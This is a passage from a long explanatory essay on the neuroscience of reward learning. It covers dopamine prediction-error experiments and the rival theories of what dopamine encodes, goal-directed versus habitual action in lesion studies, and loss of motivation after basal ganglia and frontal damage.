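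Recordings can't show that the signal causes learning. A stricter test uses an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. Once a rat has learned that a tone reliably predicts food, it learns very little about a light added to the tone, even though the light also comes before the food every time. The tone already predicts the food, so δ is close to 0 when the food arrives. If dopamine carries δ, an artificial burst of dopamine at that moment should make the rat learn about the light.

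Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tried this with rats whose dopamine cells they could switch on with a laser. The rats first learned to put their heads in a port for sugar water when they heard a sound. The experimenters then added a light to the sound and gave the same sugar water. One group received one second of stimulation with each delivery of sugar water. One control group received the same stimulation between trials, and a second received the laser but had no light-sensitive protein in its dopamine cells.

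The experimenters then presented the light alone, without sugar. On the first trial, rats that had received stimulation with the sugar spent more time in the port than either control group did. Averaged over three trials, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), perhaps because all the rats quickly learned that no sugar was coming. In a separate test, stimulating the cells while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours didn't make them prefer that flavour, so the stimulation probably hadn't just made the sugar better.

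Steinberg and colleagues also tested the opposite case by replacing the sugar with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest, while rats that received stimulation with the water mostly kept visiting the port. A day later, without stimulation, those rats still reached the port faster than controls but no longer spent more time there. Dudhabhate and Costa add that other groups have mimicked negative errors by inhibiting dopamine cells.

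Dopamine's effect on learning also depends on its timing. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, mice chose left or right after seeing an image. Changing the activity of their dopamine cells affected what they learned if it was done at the outcome, but not if it was done when the image appeared. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that dopamine at the time of an outcome can cause learning. They provide less evidence about whether it does so by signalling δ.

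### Optimistic and pessimistic cells

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found that dopamine cells differ in whether they signal the same reward as better or worse than expected. Under the formula for δ, which uses a single value for each situation, they should not differ in this way. The idea for the study came from machine learning, where programs often do better if they learn the whole range of possible rewards and not just the average.

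This only requires cells to weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise. A learner that weighs good and bad surprises equally settles on a value of 0.5. If it weighs good surprises three times as heavily as bad ones, it settles on 0.75, where the upward pull of 3 × (1 − 0.75) equals the downward pull of 0.75. With the weights reversed, it settles on 0.25. A population of learners with different weightings therefore represents the spread of outcomes as well as their average.

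Dabney and colleagues checked this against recordings from mice that received rewards of varying size. In one mouse, the same 5-microlitre reward made some of the 16 recorded dopamine cells fire above their baseline and others below it. Cells that responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones tended to need a larger reward to fire above baseline, as the theory predicts for optimistic cells. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in the cortex of primates.

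This extends the standard account but keeps its main idea, since each cell still compares what happened with what it predicted. But if the extension is right, dopamine isn't quite the single global quantity that the contrast with climbing fibres depended on.

### Looking back from the reward

In the standard account, temporal difference learning, an animal learns how much reward tends to follow a cue. The strongest challenge to this account starts from the idea that an animal could instead wait until something important happens and then work out what tended to come before it.

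These questions can have very different answers. If a bell rings 100 times and food follows on 10 of them, the bell predicts food only 10% of the time. But if food never comes without the bell, the bell came before 100% of the food. Bayes' rule converts one figure into the other:

P(food after bell) = P(bell before food) × number of food deliveries ÷ number of bells = 1 × 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) built a learning model on this principle. In the model, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look for its cause. The model reproduces most of the classic results, including blocking, so they designed eleven tests for which it and the standard account made different predictions. In mice, they measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the lower striatum where the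 evidence for prediction errors had been strongest.

In the simplest test, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random times, about one every 12 seconds. The dopamine response rose over successive drops in every mouse. The standard account predicts that it will start high and fall slightly, because the first drop should be the most surprising. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need to learn that sugar was good.

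Other tests used a cue that came three seconds before sugar. When Jeong and colleagues permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds, the mice soon learned to lick later. Discounting should have made the cue worth less, but the dopamine response to it hardly changed. Dopamine also didn't dip at three seconds, when the sugar used to arrive. When the sugar stopped altogether, the dopamine response to the cue outlasted the licking.

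In the last test, one cue led to another and then to sugar, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the time of the second cue until the sugar came. Every mouse learned, although the experimenters' version of the standard account predicted that the mice would learn nothing from this.

One of the eleven results conflicts with earlier work. In the worked example, the error moves back through the delay from the reward to the cue, but Jeong and colleagues saw no such movement. *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* (Collins, Greenfield and colleagues, 2016) reports that dopamine did move back over training, towards the earliest sign of reward, in rats that had to perform a sequence of actions. The tasks were different enough that both results could be right.

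A larger difficulty is that temporal difference learning makes no predictions until someone decides what counts as a separate situation. The worked example treated the delay as one situation with its own value, and a different choice would have given different prediction errors. Jeong and colleagues concede that some unusual choice might fit their data, but they object that a theory allowing unlimited choices of this kind can't be proved wrong. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the brain learns some other way.

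The dispute has continued in later experiments. Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials, which weakens the link between a cue and its reward. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they had their own cue, which Qian and colleagues took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as equivalent. Every reward would then still have followed the same cue as far as the mice could tell, which would have protected the original association. This explanation could be true, but it was added after the result and needs its own test.

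The retrospective model's more distinctive prediction is that the amount learned from each reward depends on the time between rewards. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* derives this rule. With the settings that fit the paper's data best, learning from each reward would be almost ten times greater when rewards are ten minutes apart than when they are one minute apart. Ordinary temporal difference learning has a fixed learning rate and does not predict this.

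Dopamine also sometimes ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the standard account could explain these ramps with a small change to how value grows near the goal. But *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that the ramps depend on the time between trials, and that change doesn't obviously explain why.

### How much to learn, and what to repeat

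*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) proposes that dopamine sets the learning rate, which is how much an animal learns from a trial, and that some other signal determines what it learns. Unlike δ, a learning rate affects only the size of a change, not its direction.

In one experiment, thirsty mice heard a tone and received sweetened water 1.5 seconds after it began. They gradually learned to collect the water faster, partly by starting to lick before it came. If dopamine were the error signal that drives this learning, mice with larger dopamine responses to the early rewards should have learned more. But among the nine mice, those with larger responses tended to end up preparing less for the water (r = −0.85).

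Their main experiment depended on how each trial's result compared with what the mouse expected. A mouse usually did well on trials when it licked in advance, so small slips made the result slightly worse, on average, than it had come to expect. Trials without advance licking tended to go slightly better than expected. Extra dopamine on the licking trials should therefore increase licking if dopamine reinforces whatever the mouse just did, but reduce it if dopamine amplifies learning from errors, because the errors on those trials are mostly negative.

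Coddington and colleagues roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to the reward. Mice that received the extra dopamine on licking trials ended up licking less before the reward than mice that received it on the other trials. When the experimenters gave four new mice much stronger and longer stimulation on licking trials, licking increased, as the standard account predicts.

Natural dopamine bursts in this task lasted 0.2 seconds or less, whereas Steinberg and colleagues' earlier experiment stimulated dopamine cells for a full second at a time. Their rats may therefore have learned from a signal that the cells rarely produce by themselves. But the groups in the licking experiment had only five and six mice, and its interpretation depends on estimates of what each mouse expected. It would be premature to dismiss a large literature because of it.

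Greenstreet and colleagues found a different signal in the tail, or back, of the striatum. Dopamine there rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and hardly responded to reward. They argue that it carries an action prediction error, the action taken minus the action predicted. If a mouse has a 20% tendency to go left after a high tone and goes left, the error is 0.8. After long practice, the tendency might be 95% and the error 0.05. As their account predicts, the signal shrank with training and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on it.

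Stimulating this dopamine at the moment of choice made mice more likely to repeat the choice later in the session. Stimulating it at the outcome had no effect, and the mice did not prefer a place where they received the stimulation. The signal seems to strengthen the tendency to repeat a choice, whatever its result.

In a simulation, a learner with only this signal kept choosing at random, because it repeated what it had done before. When Greenstreet and colleagues added a second learner trained by reward prediction errors, the pair learned faster than the reward learner did alone. The reward learner found the right response, and the repetition learner then made it stable. Results from real mice fit this quite well, since silencing cells in the tail began to affect their choices consistently only once they were right more than 65% of the time. But the same region also responds to threats,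 and no one knows yet how the two roles are related.

The action prediction error has the same form as the supervised rule, target minus output, with the animal's own action as the target. Part of the basal ganglia may therefore learn by predicting what the animal does, which doesn't fit Doya's division of labour.

### If the standard account is partly wrong

Dopamine may also help animals learn about things that have no value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which artificially triggered dopamine release led rats to learn that one event follows another, without making the earlier event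 valuable in itself. Dudhabhate and Costa think the standard account will probably need major improvement or replacement. Costa helped develop one of the alternatives, but the range of conflicting results supports their judgement.

Much of this account would hold whatever dopamine encodes. The two basal ganglia pathways oppose each other in selecting actions, and dopamine at the right moment changes what an animal does later. Temporal difference learning would still work as a method, and programs have used it to master backgammon and chess.

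The rival models also rely on reward. The retrospective model assumes that some events, such as a taste of sugar, matter to the animal from the start. Coddington and colleagues' model compares how quickly the mouse got its water with how quickly it expected to, and the repetition learner depends on a reward learner to find the right response. So the claim that animals learn from reward, partly through the basal ganglia, is much safer than the claim that dopamine is δ.

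However, the comparison with reinforcement fine-tuning would be weaker if dopamine also reinforces repetition, adjusts learning rates and helps animals learn the order of neutral events. A score attached to a finished answer would then resemble only part of what dopamine does. Some of its other functions look more like learning to predict, which in the argument belonged to the cerebellum and to pretraining.

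Dopamine release also depends on an animal's current needs. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food pellets or sugar solution and then offered them choices between the two. Dopamine release quickly fell for the reward they had just filled up on, and it recovered when the rats were hungry again. A critic that stored one number for each situation would have had to relearn that number through experience. The rats' dopamine system apparently used information about which reward was coming and whether they still wanted it.

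## Goal-directed action and habit in the animal brain

Evidence that the basal ganglia learn from reward does not show whether that learning produces goal pursuit, because learning from reward can also produce habits. Psychologists have two main tests for telling goal-directed actions from habits. Lesion experiments using these tests show that the two kinds of behavior depend on partly different circuits.

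### Devaluing the outcome

Outcome devaluation usually goes like this:

1. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for sucrose.
2. Away from the lever, they make the sucrose worthless to the rat. They either let the rat fill up on it or follow it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. They check that the rat now eats or drinks less of it.
4. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses, without delivering any sucrose.

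A rat that was pressing to get sucrose should now press much less than a rat whose sucrose is still good, while a rat that was pressing from habit should press about as much.

The test works only if the experimenters withhold the sucrose in the last step. If pressing still produced it, the rat could learn from experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a habit would weaken. Without that feedback, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings sucrose and that sucrose is no longer worth having.

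Suppose every lever press earned food during training, and the food was worth 1. One kind of learner stores a single value for pressing, while another separately stores the probability that pressing brings food and the food's current value.

| | Stored value of pressing | Chance of food × present worth |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| After devaluation, before the next press | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

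The stored value is still 1 when the test begins because the rat didn't press the lever while the food was losing its worth. It falls during the test because presses now earn nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, it drops to 0.9 after the first press and 0.81 after the second, whether or not the food has lost its worth. Since every animal eventually slows down, experimenters look for a difference between the devalued and control conditions.

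Feeding an animal until it is full could also make it generally sluggish. To rule this out, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* compared two flavours of the same liquid food. Each mouse pressed a lever for one flavour and received the other outside the training sessions. After limited training, mice pressed less when they had just filled up on the flavour they worked for than when they had just filled up on the other.

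### Breaking the link between action and outcome

The other test, contingency degradation, changes whether pressing affects the chance of getting food, without changing the food itself. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance otherwise. The experimenters then add free pellets, with a 5% chance in every second when it doesn't press. Pressing is followed by a pellet as often as before, but it no longer raises the chance of getting one (0.05 − 0.05 = 0). An animal that presses because pressing brings food should press less.

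The simplest form of this test is hard to interpret. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* explains that free food might just encourage the animal to stay near the place where food arrives, which leaves less time for pressing. Later versions add a second action that earns a different reward, and leave the link between that action and its reward intact. If free food were only a distraction, the animal should perform both actions less.

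An animal could pass even this version of the test without representing the food. In the mouse experiment in *Inhibiting Rho kinase promotes goal-directed decision making and blocks habitual responding*, the degraded response also earned food less often than before, so a learner with stored values could lower the value of that response through ordinary experience. Sensitivity to degradation is therefore useful evidence of goal-directed action, but sensitivity to devaluation, when tested without feedback, is harder to explain in any other way.

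### When actions become habits

Practice is the best-known cause of habits in rats. In one experiment, each rat earned about 50 rewards of one food by pressing a lever in one chamber, and about 500 rewards of another food by pressing a lever in a second chamber. The experimenters then let the rat eat one of the foods for an hour. Filling up on a food made healthy rats press its lever less if they had practised on that lever only lightly, but made no detectable difference if they had practised on it heavily. The same rat could therefore have one goal-directed action and one habit on the same day.

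The reward schedule also affects whether an action becomes a habit. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of earning food, so an animal that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much. If the chance is 1 in 10, the animal gets about two pellets a minute from 20 presses and about four from 40. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If the wait averages a minute, the animal gets about one pellet a minute at either pace. Animals are more likely to form habits on interval schedules, where pressing faster makes little difference to how much food they get.

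*Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* describes an experiment in which the same mice learned to press a lever on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. After devaluation, healthy mice pressed less in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting. The statistical support was borderline (p = 0.05), but the result agrees with earlier work on these schedules. Mice with damage to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, kept pressing in both settings. They could still press the lever, so the damage apparently affected their use of the outcome's value more than the movement itself.

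### Lesions that separate the two

The striatum contains regions that support both goal-directed and habitual control. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats on interval schedules to press a lever for sucrose, then used lithium chloride to make some of them averse to the sucrose. The averse rats drank less of it whether or not they had brain damage. When they returned to the lever, the healthy ones pressed as if nothing had changed. Those with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part, pressed less, so losing this part of the basal ganglia had made them more responsive to the value of the outcome.

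A second experiment added rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the upper part nearer the middle of the brain. These rats pressed for devalued sucrose just as healthy rats did, so the effect of dorsolateral damage was specific. The experiment could not show what the dorsomedial striatum does, because the training had already made the healthy rats habitual. In 2005, the same group used training that leaves healthy rats goal-directed. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, before or after training, made rats insensitive to devaluation, and so did temporarily silencing that area with a drug.

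Dopamine is also involved in forming habits. *Lesion to the nigrostriatal dopamine system disrupts stimulus-response habit formation* reports that damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsal striatum disrupts habit formation, much as dorsolateral lesions do. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* concludes from such results that animals with this damage remain goal-directed throughout a task. A dopamine signal in the basal ganglia can therefore train behaviour that does not depend on its outcome.

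Goal-directed control also needs areas well beyond the striatum. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* gives this summary of the rat experiments:

| Damaged area | Still sensitive to devaluation? | Still sensitive to contingency degradation? |
|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex | No | No |
| Dorsomedial striatum | No | No |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | No | No |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Yes | No |
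| Core of the nucleus accumbens | No | Yes |

The prelimbic cortex is part of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. *The role of prelimbic cortex in instrumental conditioning* (Corbit and Balleine, 2003) is one of several studies that found deficits after prelimbic damage. In the two-lever experiment, rats with prelimbic lesions were insensitive to devaluation on both levers, including the one they had hardly practised. Rats with lesions of the neighbouring infralimbic cortex stayed sensitive on both, even after 500 rewards. This suggests that a well-practised rat still has the knowledge it needs to act for the outcome, and that the infralimbic cortex helps habit control its behaviour instead.

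The prelimbic cortex seems to matter mainly while the animal is learning what its action produces. Damage after training has little effect on the animal's response to devaluation, unlike damage to the dorsomedial striatum. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, report that rats with medial prefrontal damage can still adapt to some changes in the effects of their actions.

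The basolateral amygdala, a group of cells deep in the temporal lobe, helps assign value to particular outcomes. Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, trained rats to press one lever for pellets and another for sucrose. They let each rat eat one of the foods for an hour, then gave it both levers for ten minutes, during which neither lever delivered food. Ten healthy rats and ten with damage to the central amygdala pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten. Twenty rats with basolateral damage pressed the two levers at similar rates.

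When Corbit and Balleine repeated the test with the levers delivering food, the basolateral group gradually improved, and by the last minute it clearly favoured the lever for the other food. These rats could learn from food as it arrived but did badly when they had to anticipate its changed value.

The basolateral amygdala and prelimbic cortex probably contribute different information about an outcome, without one having to pass its result to the other. Coutureau, Marchand and Di Scala (2009), in *Goal-directed responding is sensitive to lesions to the prelimbic cortex*, damaged the prelimbic cortex on one side of rats' brains and the basolateral amygdala on the other. Each rat kept one working copy of each structure, but in opposite hemispheres, so the two couldn't easily work together. The rats remained sensitive to devaluation.

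The role of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, differs between species. In rats, damage there affects how the animal responds to contingency degradation but not to devaluation, whereas primates need the area to respond normally to both. Marmosets with orbitofrontal or anterior cingulate damage learned to respond for juice at normal rates, but kept responding equally on both options after responding on one no longer changed their chance of getting juice. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* proposes that separate parts of the primate orbitofrontal cortex update an outcome's value and choose a goal.

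People show a similar pattern. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which volunteers learned two actions, each of which earned a different food, and then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. They chose the action for that food less often, and activity in part of their orbitofrontal cortex fell when they did choose it. Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, discuss six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobe. These patients had more trouble adjusting their choices when the goal changed than healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage did.

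Recordings support the division between the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum less clearly than lesion studies do. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, activity in the two regions became more alike as training went on, and differences in activity explained little of why some rats were more sensitive to devaluation than others. Both regions may take part in most actions, even if only one is essential for a given kind of control.

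The effect of a lesion can also depend on the kind of damage, so a brain region is not simply on or off. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* found that inflammation in the rear dorsomedial striatum prevented habits in rats. Destroying the cells there instead abolishes goal-directed control. The rats with inflammation were also willing to press more times for a single reward.

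### Model-based and model-free control

The two columns in the devaluation example correspond closely to Doya's reactive and predictive selection. Machine learning researchers use "model-free control" for choosing by stored values and "model-based control" for working out the consequences of each action at the moment of choice.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses both a model of its actions' consequences and stored values, and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate. A model makes good use of limited experience, because once a rat learns that sucrose is bad, it can re-evaluate every action that leads to sucrose. But working through a long chain of consequences takes effort, and errors build up. Stored values take little computation to use, but they are slow to learn because reward prediction errors pass value back one step at a time.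 The model is therefore more reliable early in training, until long practice allows the stored values to become as reliable.

This explains, without assuming that habits are a defect, why practice can produce them. It predicts that actions close to the reward should stay goal-directed for longer, since there are fewer steps to consider. Rats that still press a lever for devalued food do sometimes hold back from going to the food tray, the last step before eating.

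*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that the model-free account and older theories of habit agree on the central point, that past rewards rather than present goals drive the response. They differ on what the animal has stored. A model-free learner stores a high value for pressing a lever because pressing it earned a lot of reward. In the older theories, the animal links a cue directly to an action and need not store any value.

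### Habits from repetition alone

A habit could also form simply because the animal has repeated an action many times. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces the ideas of learning from reward and learning from repetition to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. He proposed over a century ago that actions become more likely when they are rewarded (the law of effect) and when they are repeated, regardless of reward (the law of exercise). Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the first law and mostly ignored the second.

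Some recent experiments support the second. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* found that people were more likely to choose a response they had made often, whatever reward it had earned, although reward had a larger effect. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* explained people's habits through repetition alone, using a computational model in which a habit was stronger the more often someone had carried out a sequence of actions. Practising the sequence made people faster and more accurate, and it helped most when the habitual sequence was also the right one for their goal.

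This second result depends on one model of one task, so it doesn't rule out stored values elsewhere. But the action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice is a plausible mechanism for learning by repetition. An animal that fails the devaluation test is not acting for the outcome, but failing the test doesn't show whether a stored value or repetition alone drives the behaviour. In either case, reward could have started it.

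Habits have been hard to produce experimentally in healthy people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. Only one earlier study had reported that long training had this effect in people. Laboratory training may be too short compared with years of brushing one's teeth, or people may form the habit and then override it when they have time to think. Either way, the animal results apply less directly to people than accounts of human habit sometimes suggest.

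People sometimes keep pursuing an outcome after it has been devalued, but not always out of habit. In *Building Agency*, Aenugu (2027) had people pursue long-term goals in games resembling board games, and occasionally made a goal less valuable partway through. People stuck with these goals for too long. Aenugu explains this by "goal momentum", which combines how much progress someone has made with how fast they are progressing, and so roughly tracks how soon they will finish. Someone who is nearly done may continue because they are close to the outcome, which is a goal-directed reason, even if a poor one. Persistence after devaluation is therefore better evidence of habit in a rat pressing one lever than in a person partway through a long project.

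### Where an outcome gets its worth

Model-based control requires an estimate of what food is currently worth to the animal, and predicting food more accurately doesn't provide one. Much of the information for this estimate comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which monitor the state of the body. Some cells in the hypothalamus become active when an animal lacks food, and when experimenters switch them on, even a well-fed mouse soon begins to eat. Other cells respond to a shortage of water or salt.

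The brainstem can evaluate some tastes without the forebrain, but this isn't enough to make an animal pursue food that tastes good. A rat whose brainstem is disconnected from its forebrain still swallows sugar solution placed in its mouth and rejects a bitter one. It doesn't look for food, though, so experimenters have to feed it.

A change in hunger also doesn't automatically change what an animal will work for. In experiments from the early 1990s, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for a food and then tested them when they were full. They pressed as much as hungry rats did, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. Similarly, rats trained while full did not press more when hungry unless they had already eaten the food while hungry.

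An animal has to experience a food in its new state, such as fullness, before it changes how hard it works for that food. Psychologists call this incentive learning. "Present worth" in the earlier sum is therefore the worth the animal remembers for its present state. A rat that has never eaten the food while full may still use a worth of 1 when it is full. The sum is then 1 × 1 = 1, which is wrong even though the rat is acting for the outcome. An experimenter using a badly designed devaluation test could mistake this for habit. Experimenters who use lithium chloride usually pair it with the food more than once, which lets the rat taste the food again after it has become unpleasant.

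Parkes and Balleine (2013), in *Incentive memory*, propose that the basolateral amygdala encodes a food's value and that the insular cortex, which receives information about taste and the state of the body, retrieves that value when the animal chooses. This fits the finding that rats with amygdala damage fail to anticipate a food's changed value.

Some behaviour doesn't need incentive learning. In one experiment, rats learned that a lever's appearance signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they avoided the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, before they had tasted salt in this new state. However, they were approaching a cue, and hadn't learned an action that earned the salt. The brain may update a cue's attractiveness directly from the body's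 needs, while it updates the value of an action's outcome through experience.

### Prediction joined to valuation

These experiments suggest that when a goal-directed animal chooses, it must at least predict what an action will bring and evaluate how much that outcome is worth to it now. If either fails, the animal may still act, but not for the outcome. Some patients with frontal damage can accurately explain a rule or intention and then act against it, which *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* describes as a failure to turn knowledge into goals. Predicting and evaluating outcomes well may therefore not be enough if the person doesn't combine the two when choosing.

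The split between a cerebellum that predicts and basal ganglia that pursue goals is therefore too coarse. One part of the striatum is essential for goal-directed action, while damage to another part makes rats more goal-directed. The predictions that matter for devaluation depend heavily on the prefrontal cortex and its connections through the thalamus and striatum. The cerebellum may contribute too, but these experiments give no evidence that it is the main source of the predictions used to choose between foods.

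The argument from the brain therefore needs a qualification to its second claim, that the basal ganglia learn from reward and that goal pursuit fails without them. Goal-directed choice does depend on part of the basal ganglia, but learning from reward in the same structures can also lead an animal to work for food it will not eat.

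## How damage to the basal ganglia and frontal lobes removes motivation

A rat with a damaged striatum still presses a lever, but it may do so from habit where a healthy rat would press for the food. By contrast, some people with damage to the basal ganglia or the frontal lobes do almost nothing unless someone asks them to. These cases are the clearest human evidence that goal pursuit can fail without working basal ganglia, although most people with basal ganglia damage don't become this inactive.

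### Patients who act when someone asks

The French neurologist Dominique Laplane first described the condition, often called auto-activation deficit, in 1981, in a young man whose brain damage followed a wasp sting. According to *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981), the man had strong compulsions and a "mental vacuum", without the anxiety and doubt of an ordinary neurosis. *Empty mind* (Baars, 2002) summarises a later account by Laplane and Bruno Dubois of what seems to be the same patient, a businessman who did almost nothing all day but could play high-level bridge when someone got him started. Another patient spent 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin mowing, until his son told him to move.

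Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Within a few weeks he lost interest in his profession and his hobbies. A scan showed small strokes on both sides of the brain, mainly in the head of the caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said. In seven years of follow-up he never began a conversation with his neurologist, though he answered questions briefly and sensibly. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said that he had been thinking of nothing.

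His memory and concentration were normal, his general intelligence was high, and he could still do some of his teaching as a routine. But he did very badly on a card-sorting test that depends on learning from success and failure, because the person has to work out the rules from being told only whether each choice is right or wrong. After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule. So even when prompted, he did not do everything normally.

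Damage to the globus pallidus, which receives much of the striatum's output, can have similar effects. Habib describes a 19-year-old woman with pallidal damage on both sides after carbon monoxide poisoning. She lay down under an umbrella on a beach and stayed there when the shade moved. Her parents found her hours later, badly sunburned. Her doctors reported that patients like her acted correctly in response to external stimulation, but tended to stop when it ended.

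Prompting doesn't always work, and Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013) describe its effect as only partial in *Sleep and dream mentations in auto-activation deficit*. Still, these patients could easily pick up a glass but may not reach for it until someone suggests it. This is almost the reverse of cerebellar damage, in which a person reaches for the glass but misses it.

### From apathy to akinetic mutism

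Apathy is the mildest and broadest of several overlapping terms that neurologists use for lost motivation. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2019), in *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, define it as a loss of motivation that reduces goal-directed behaviour, and estimate that it affects about 30% of people with Parkinson's disease and half of those with Alzheimer's. They quote a woman with disease of the brain's small blood vessels who had stopped sewing, knitting and reading. "I keep threatening to pick up a book," she told her doctor, but she never did. She described her mood as good, and she enjoyed the cinema when her daughter took her.

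Abulia is more severe. The person shows little initiative and has less spontaneous thought and emotional response. Auto-activation deficit is about as severe, but prompting the person restores much of what is missing.

Akinetic mutism is the most severe form of this loss of motivation. Patients are awake and may follow people with their eyes, but they hardly move or speak, and they don't start eating or drinking. Hugh Cairns and colleagues described it in 1941 in a patient with a cyst in the third ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain. An outside event can briefly restore action. *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism* (Arnts, van Erp and colleagues) describes a "telephone effect", in which a ringing phone makes a patient suddenly move and speak. The ability disappears when the stimulus ends. One patient, later asked why she had not talked during her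 illness, answered that "nothing ever came to mind".

The most severe cases follow damage to both sides of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Strokes there can cause akinetic mutism, as can damage near the midline that interrupts dopamine fibres running from the midbrain to the forebrain. Damage to one side of the cingulate usually causes only a temporary loss of motivation.

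But cingulate damage alone may not be enough to cause akinetic mutism, since surgeons have deliberately damaged the area on both sides to treat patients without causing it. Arnts and colleagues think that the worst cases also involve damage to neighbouring areas, especially the supplementary motor area, which helps to start movements. *Clinical consequences of corticectomies involving the supplementary motor area in man* (1977) reports on three people who stopped speaking and barely moved after surgeons removed part of the supplementary motor area. They recovered in stages until they had trouble only with alternating movements of the hands.

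### How often basal ganglia damage removes initiative

Case reports of striking patients don't show how common abulia is. In *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, Bhatia and Marsden (1994) analysed 240 published cases of damage to the caudate nucleus, the putamen (the other large part of the striatum) or the globus pallidus. Abulia was the most common behavioural problem, but only 13% of the patients (about 31) were recorded as having it.

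Symptoms varied with the location of the damage. Abulia occurred in 28% of patients with caudate damage but in only 10% of those with damage to the putamen or globus pallidus. Dystonia, in which muscles contract involuntarily, was much more common in patients with putamen or globus pallidus damage (49%) than in those with caudate damage (9%).

These percentages are rough. Doctors writing about a movement disorder may not have asked whether the patient had lost initiative, while they were more likely to publish a case if the patient was unusually inert. In a later series of 25 people with caudate strokes, cited by Habib, 15 had abulia. Most of the 209 patients also had damage to only part of their basal ganglia, so their cases don't show that anyone could pursue goals without the basal ganglia. Still, some patients have kept their motivation after extensive damage to the caudate on both sides,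 according to Arnts and colleagues. The evidence therefore supports, at most, the claim that damage to particular parts of the basal ganglia stops goal pursuit in some patients.

### Which connections matter

Habib argues that damage has to interrupt a loop to remove motivation. The anterior cingulate cortex sends signals to the lower striatum, which connects through the lower pallidum and the thalamus back to the cingulate. If motivation depends on the whole loop, damage at any point should have similar effects, as long as it breaks the loop on both sides of the brain.

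The best evidence that loss of motivation depends on damage to both sides of the brain comes from a patient who had two strokes several years apart. The first damaged the right caudate nucleus. The second damaged fibres beneath the inner frontal cortex on the left, and only then did the patient lose motivation. In another case, after small strokes in the thalamus on both sides, a successful travelling salesman would get dressed and then go back to bed or sit in an armchair all day. But Arnts and colleagues note that 18 of the 64 patients with caudate damage in Bhatia and Marsden's survey had abulia, and 15 of those 18 had damage on only one side. Habib suggests that the effects of one-sided damage may be temporary.

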